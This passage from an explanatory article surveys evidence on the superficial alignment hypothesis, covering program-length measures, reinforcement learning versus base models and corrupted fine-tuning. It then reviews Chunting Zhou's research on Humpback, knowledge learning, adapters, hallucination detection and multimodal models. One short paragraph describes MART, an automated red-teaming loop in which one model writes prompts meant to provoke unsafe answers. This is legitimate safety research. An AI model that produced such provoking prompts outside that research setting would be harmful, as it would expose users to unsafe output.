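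The measure puts three kinds of evidence on one scale:

- **Training data.** The program contains a compressed set of examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. Its length is the script plus the compressed examples.
- **Adapters.** These are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The program stores them, usually at 16 bits per weight.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before each question.

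Standard software libraries count as part of the machine, so they add nothing to the length.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Most of the program is Python script, which leaves less than 200 bytes for the examples. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the result is very strong evidence that the model already had most of the ability it needed to solve the problems.

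Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer both earlier critiques. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a model may need only a short program to do a task well but a long one to do it better. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and even their longest programs barely improved on that. Rising scores are therefore compatible with the hypothesis, as long as it is stated for a specific level of performance. They reply to Chen and colleagues that the last layer has no special status. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate.

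Both replies seem right, but they make the hypothesis less definite. The paper leaves open how short a program must be, and how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so each reader has to choose the thresholds.

The results for full performance are also weaker evidence for the hypothesis. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, levelled off on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to store all the model's weights again. The true minimum is probably far lower, since the GSM8K training set is only about 4 megabytes and a program could in principle contain the data and repeat the training. The paper acknowledges that all its lengths are upper bounds and that nobody can compute the shortest program.

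Post-training made the programs far shorter. Before it, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, extra length hardly helped beyond 10,000 bits. The authors interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to access. But SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, which seems to be more than easier access. These results are harder to interpret because, as the authors note, both models' post-training data included the training sets for these tests. The "pretrained" checkpoints also seem to come from the end of the first training stage. If so, the comparison also includes the effects of a middle stage, 3.2 trillion tokens long for SmolLM3, that many people would count as pretraining.

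A short program doesn't prove that the model already had a skill, because the measure counts the program's bits and ignores its running time. A short program could generate millions of problems, check the model's attempts and train it on the successes for months. The model might finish with skills it didn't have before, and the change would still count as small.

### Practice with an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is very close to that program. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Does this create new abilities, or make the model use its old ones more often?

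Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. Pass@k for large k therefore counts problems that the model can solve only occasionally, while a high pass@1 requires it to solve them reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In one training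 run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues call this a narrowing of what the model can solve.

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach a correct answer by luck, so the authors read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning did widen the range of problems a model could solve. This is evidence against the idea that imitation teaches only format, and it suggests that the LIMO and s1 models, which were trained on such solutions, learned more than style.

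Work from 2026 mostly confirms the pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the ones they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, after subtracting the reverse cases, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up. All 20 models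 had already learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning, so the study shows little about what such training could add to a plain base model.

### Cases of new ability

ProRL (2025), a project that prolonged reinforcement learning, reported the opposite. According to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the training extended a model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles about letter shapes. Yang's 20 models include ProRL's second version. At that model's own token limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. The two findings are compatible because physics and puzzles are different tests.

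Sun, Cao and colleagues provide a cleaner example. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. So the team first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then its score rose sharply until it solved all of them.

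It's hard to describe this as bringing out an old ability, although the model may have assembled the solution from familiar parts. Other studies suggest that such recombination is common. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They found that trained models could handle more numbers and new solution structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems chained together. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. These scores are average accuracy, so the gain could partly reflect better reliability.

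Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing reconciliation, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on those problems and on even longer ones. The models also needed some exposure during pretraining, since skills transferred to a different kind of story when it made up 1% of the pretraining data but not when it made up 0.1%. On this account, Yue, Chen and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested familiar kinds of mathematics and code. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the exact thresholds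 may not carry over to large ones.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives a different explanation, the order of training. Reinforcement learning improved pass@32 when it started from a pretraining checkpoint, but not when the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue, Chen and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments.

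Even when reinforcement learning only improves reliability, it may do more than teach a format. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. That part looks like style, much like the shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues found. The larger remaining part came from choices later in the solution, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it.

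Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a capability. If one success in 256 attempts is enough, pretraining supplies most capabilities. But someone who needs a correct answer the first time would reasonably say that the post-trained model can do something the base model can't.

### Starting from wrong sums

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai tested what supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contribute to post-training. They planted errors in GSM8K solutions, varying the type of error, its position, whether the final answer was also wrong, and the share of examples with errors. This gave 361 training sets, including one with no errors. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, on each set, then applied reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

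After fine-tuning alone, average pass@2 fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example contained errors. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. The team then fine-tuned on just eight three-line examples of simple addition, all with wrong answers (one gave 655 + 115 as 26). After reinforcement learning, this version reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the one fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% for one with no fine-tuning.

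Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches form and reinforcement learning teaches function. The claim about fine-tuning fits LIMA well, since eight wrong sums can't teach a model mathematics. The exact ranking is less certain because eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, so results may vary considerably from run to run. Still, nearly all the larger sets of simple sums also beat the full solutions. The study covers one small model and one dataset.

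The second half is harder to establish, because the grader accepted only answers in the exact format. The version without fine-tuning often formatted its work badly, so its 35% score probably understates its mathematical ability. With 32 attempts per problem, it reached 80.1%, less than 10 percentage points behind the others.

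## What else has Zhou worked on?

Zhou had been publishing on language processing for eight years before LIMA. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists two such papers from 2015 in its entry *Chunting Zhou*. One of them introduced C-LSTM, a text classifier in which a convolutional network extracts short phrases and a recurrent network processes them in order.

Zhou then did a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University with Graham Neubig, who works on machine translation. They published their first joint papers in 2017. During the PhD, Zhou interned at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta). Zhou later joined Meta and was still at FAIR in February 2024. Biomedical papers under the same name are by someone else. Zhou's published claims about alignment come from papers with several coauthors, 14 in LIMA's case, so they may not reflect Zhou's personal views.

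### More data, if the data are good

Three months after LIMA, Zhou and four of its other authors returned to the question of training data with three new colleagues. Good examples are slow to write by hand, as the LIMA team had admitted. But the web is full of passages that would make a good answer to some instruction, and a model can supply the missing instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, turned this idea into a training loop:

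1. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. One copy learned to answer instructions. A second copy learned the reverse task of guessing the instruction from the answer.
2. The reversed model wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 web passages.
3. The answering model rated every new pair on a five-point scale, and the team kept only the best.
4. They fine-tuned the base model again on the original pairs plus the new ones. The improved model then rated all the candidates afresh, and the team trained a final model, Humpback, on the new selection.

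The name comes from backtranslation, an older machine translation method in which a model generates the missing source sentence for a real target sentence. After the second round, 41,821 pairs remained, or about one in twelve. The team also added a sentence to every example to identify its source, so that the model could distinguish an assistant's style from a web page's.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA had narrowly beaten. Humpback won 83.7% of the time and LIMA 62.7%. Both models had 65 billion parameters. Human raters also preferred Humpback to LIMA in a direct comparison. Some of the advantage may come from length, since the selected web passages were about 50% longer than the human-written answers, and models used as judges tend to rate long answers more highly.

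The experiments on data quantity bear more directly on LIMA. The team varied the number of training examples for the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding unfiltered pairs didn't help, but adding highly rated pairs kept improving the win rate, and neither the small model nor the large one had levelled off at 40,000 examples. The team fitted the win rate *w* to the number of examples *N* with the formula *w* = α log *N* + *C*, in which a larger α means more benefit from each doubling of the data. Humpback's data had an α of 6.95, compared with 2.86 for LIMA's and 1.99 for the machine-generated Alpaca set.

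Li and colleagues contrast this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they paraphrase as the claim that a few thousand good examples are sufficient. It does conflict with the slogan "less is more", since LIMA's plateau disappeared once the added data were more varied. But it doesn't refute a claim about what is sufficient, and neither do the rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

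The extra examples also probably taught the model little it didn't already know. Of the 41 test prompts on which the web data turned a failure into a win, 30 asked for information or advice and only 3 for reasoning. The team also ran MMLU, which the LIMA paper had left out. Without any examples in the prompt, LLaMA 65B scored 54.8% and Humpback 59.0%. With five examples, LLaMA reached 63.4%. The base model evidently had more knowledge than it had shown without examples, and a short prompt brought out more of it than 45,000 training examples did. This supports the hypothesis, at least for knowledge.

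The selection step was essential. Training on the unfiltered web pairs alone sometimes made the model worse as the data grew. Even the filtered pairs were no better than the same sort of human-written data, and the large gains came from combining the two. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) builds on both steps of the method and also identifies filtering as critical, especially with a lot of data. Surprisingly, training on the filtered pairs helped even though the models that rated them let through many that a human expert would have rejected.

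Neither LIMA nor Humpback had much training against harmful requests. MART, which Zhou and seven colleagues released in November 2023, automates this training. One model writes prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, a second model responds, and automatic scoring selects examples to train both models for the next round. After four rounds, a model with little earlier safety training gave up to 84.7% fewer unsafe answers on hostile test prompts.

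### Questions before documents

Humpback relied on knowledge its base model had gained in pretraining. Zhou's next paper on the subject was about how a model can learn facts that appeared after its pretraining ended. The usual method is to continue pretraining on new documents and then fine-tune on questions and answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, found that this works poorly and that reversing the order works much better.

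They collected Wikipedia articles about 2023, mostly too recent to be in Llama-2's training data, and had a language model write roughly five questions about each. The test covered 256 articles about films. Another 1,720 articles and their questions were available for training. They trained the model on the test articles but not the test questions, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

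| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New documents only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their documents, then new documents | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| The same, with a first round of questions alone | 48.1% | – |
| No training, but the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

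Surprisingly, the model could use little of the information in articles it had practically memorised. Its perplexity on them had fallen to about 1, which means that it predicted nearly every word correctly, yet it failed on about 70% of the questions. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse" and attribute it to the way documents present facts. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* mentions in passing that Jennifer Lame handled the editing, in a sentence that doesn't name the film. A model can learn to predict that sentence from the words before it without storing the fact in a form it can use to answer "who edited *Oppenheimer*?"

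If the model has already practised answering such questions, it seems to read differently. The team's explanation is that it learns how people will ask for knowledge, and then encodes new documents accordingly. They ruled out several simpler accounts:

- Practice on extra documents without questions didn't help (26.9%), so the benefit doesn't come from seeing more film articles.
- Forgetting doesn't explain the weakness of the usual recipe. When the team mixed the test documents into the question stage, to keep them fresh, accuracy stayed at 30.2%.
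- Giving extra weight to the words that answer questions, such as the editor's name, was ineffective too.

Changing only the order of the training data had a large effect. The model scored 38.2% when each practice question appeared three times before its document appeared three times, and 27.2% when the documents came first. The gap shrank to under three points when questions and documents alternated, presumably because most questions then came before a later repetition of their document.

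Training on questions alone and then on their documents gave a score of only 32.5%, because the model forgot the answers during training on the documents. Its accuracy on the practice questions fell from nearly perfect to 30%. The better versions therefore keep questions in the training data alongside the documents.

The effect carried over to other material, though less strongly. When the practice articles covered subjects other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual training method. On 93 questions that people had typed into Google, the scores were 29.0% and 21.5%. All of these are far below the model's score when it could read the article, and training hard on new documents also made it forget some older facts.

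These results partly fit LIMA's division between knowledge and format. The documents supplied every new fact, and adding questions afterwards brought only 2.7 points for the smaller model, roughly what one would expect from the hypothesis. But putting the practice questions first added another 15 to 18 points, even though they contained no facts about the test films. So instruction tuning can affect what a model later learns as well as how it presents what it knows. Raghavendra and colleagues saw something similar when their reasoning-tuned model made better use of new facts, but Jiang and colleagues isolated the order of training much more carefully. They tested only factual recall and left reasoning for future work.

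### Changing a few weights

Before LIMA reduced the number of examples, Zhou had worked on reducing the number of weights that fine-tuning has to change. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task, which becomes expensive to store. Adapters and similar methods avoid this by training only a small set of added weights. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that three popular methods are close relatives. (He and Zhou contributed equally, and rolled dice to decide the order of their names.)

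Inside the model, each layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, and turns it into another list, *h*, called a hidden state. Every one of the three methods computes a correction, Δ*h*, and combines it with *h*:

| Method | Correction Δ*h* | New hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | f(*h* W_down) W_up | *h* + Δ*h* |
| LoRA | *x* W_down W_up | *h* + *s* · Δ*h* |
| Prefix tuning | softmax(*x* W_q P_kᵀ) P_v | (1 − λ) *h* + λ Δ*h* |

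In an adapter, the matrix W_down compresses the hidden state *h* into a much shorter list, the nonlinear function f transforms that list, and W_up expands it again. This compression saves weights. If *h* has 1,000 numbers and the short list has 30, the two matrices together contain 60,000 weights, whereas a full 1,000-by-1,000 matrix contains a million. LoRA leaves out f, starts from the layer's input, and multiplies the correction by a fixed number, *s*.

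Prefix tuning also corrects the model's hidden state, though it looks quite different from an adapter at first. It places a few trainable vectors in front of the text, as if they were extra words, and the model's attention mechanism includes them in its weighted average. Because the weights add up to one, this average can be split into one average over the text and another over the prefix. If λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the new hidden state is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the prefix average. With λ at 0.2, for example, it is 80% the original and 20% correction. The number of prefix vectors plays the same role as the length of the short list in an adapter.

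Once the methods had a common form, the team could exchange their parts. Corrections computed alongside a layer, from its input, worked better than corrections computed after it. When a moderate number of weights could be trained, the corrections worked best in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. When only 0.1% of the weights could be trained, it was better to modify attention. The team combined these findings into a new method that trained 6.7% as many weights as full fine-tuning. On English-to-Romanian translation, it scored 37.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 37.3 for full fine-tuning. The two also scored almost the same on news summaries.

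Earlier researchers had claimed to match full fine-tuning while training under 1% of the weights, but He and colleagues found that this held mainly on easier classification tasks. Their own method mainly saves storage, and training with it took between 100% and 150% as long as full fine-tuning.

### Translation and unsupported words

Much of Zhou's doctoral work dealt with translation, often with scarce or poor data. A fluent translation can contain words that nothing in the original supports, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't spot them. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), Zhou, Neubig and colleagues trained a model to mark such words individually.

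Nobody had a large set of translations with the hallucinated words marked, so the team made one. They deleted some of the words from correct translations and used BART, a model that restores damaged text, to fill the gaps without access to the original sentence. The replacements were fluent but often wrong. The team compared them with the intact translations and labeled the words that had changed as hallucinations. They then fine-tuned a multilingual model to predict the labels.

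The detector reached an F1 score of 65.8 on Chinese-to-English translations by a standard system. A score of 100 would mean no missed words and no false alarms. A baseline that flagged every word without a counterpart in the source scored 29.5. The detector scored only 41.9 on a stronger translation system that hallucinated less, so it was far from a reliable warning for users.

It was still useful in training. When a translation model learns from noisy examples, researchers usually throw away the bad sentence pairs. With word-level labels, the team could ignore just the suspicious words and keep the rest of the sentence. For Chinese patents, where they had only 870 human-translated sentences and relied on machine translations for the rest, this raised the BLEU score from 20.0 to 21.0. On very noisy Sinhala and English text from the web, it raised the score from 0.14, a complete failure,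 to 5.18, which is still poor.

Zhou's other papers from these years share a loose theme of robustness. With Jiatao Gu and Neubig, Zhou studied why translation systems that produce all the words of a sentence at once learn better from another model's translations than from human ones. They found that the machine's translations are easier to imitate because they are more uniform. A 2021 paper presented a way to train multilingual translation models for the worst-served language pairs instead of the average. Zhou also worked on matching the word embeddings of two languages, studied how classifiers come to rely on spurious features (clues that happen to fit the training data and fail elsewhere), and trained models to give the same answer when prompts word the same task differently.

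### Long texts and images

Zhou also worked on model design in a series of papers led by Xuezhe Ma, another of LIMA's authors. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Luna (2021) first compresses the text into a fixed-length summary and then applies attention between each token and the summary, so the computation grows in proportion to length. Mega (2022) adds a moving average, which blends the input at each position with a fading record of what came before. This captures nearby context with little computation, and one version restricts attention to fixed-size chunks. Megalodon (2024) adapted this design to large-scale pretraining. After 2 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Megalodon had a training loss of 1.70, between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama-2 (1.75 and 1.67).

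Transfusion, which Zhou led with Lili Yu in 2024, is a single model for text and images. Image generators usually work by diffusion: they learn to remove random noise from a picture, and can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise. Earlier combined models often chopped images into discrete tokens so that a language model could predict them like words, which loses detail. Transfusion keeps images as continuous values and trains one transformer on next-token prediction and diffusion at once:

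L = L_text + λ · L_image

L_text is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, L_image is the error in estimating the noise added to a picture, and λ sets the balance between them. (This λ is unrelated to the one in prefix tuning.) The model processes text from left to right, but all parts of an image can attend to each other. In controlled comparisons with Chameleon, Meta's earlier model based on discrete image tokens, Transfusion made better images from text descriptions with less than a third of the compute.

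Zhou coauthored two successors. Mixture-of-Transformers (2024) uses separate weights for text and images in most of the network, while attention still runs across both. In Chameleon's setting, it matched the performance of an ordinary model of the same size with 55.8% of the computation. LMFusion (late 2024) starts with a trained Llama-3, freezes its text weights and trains a parallel set for images, so the model learns to handle images without losing any of its language ability.
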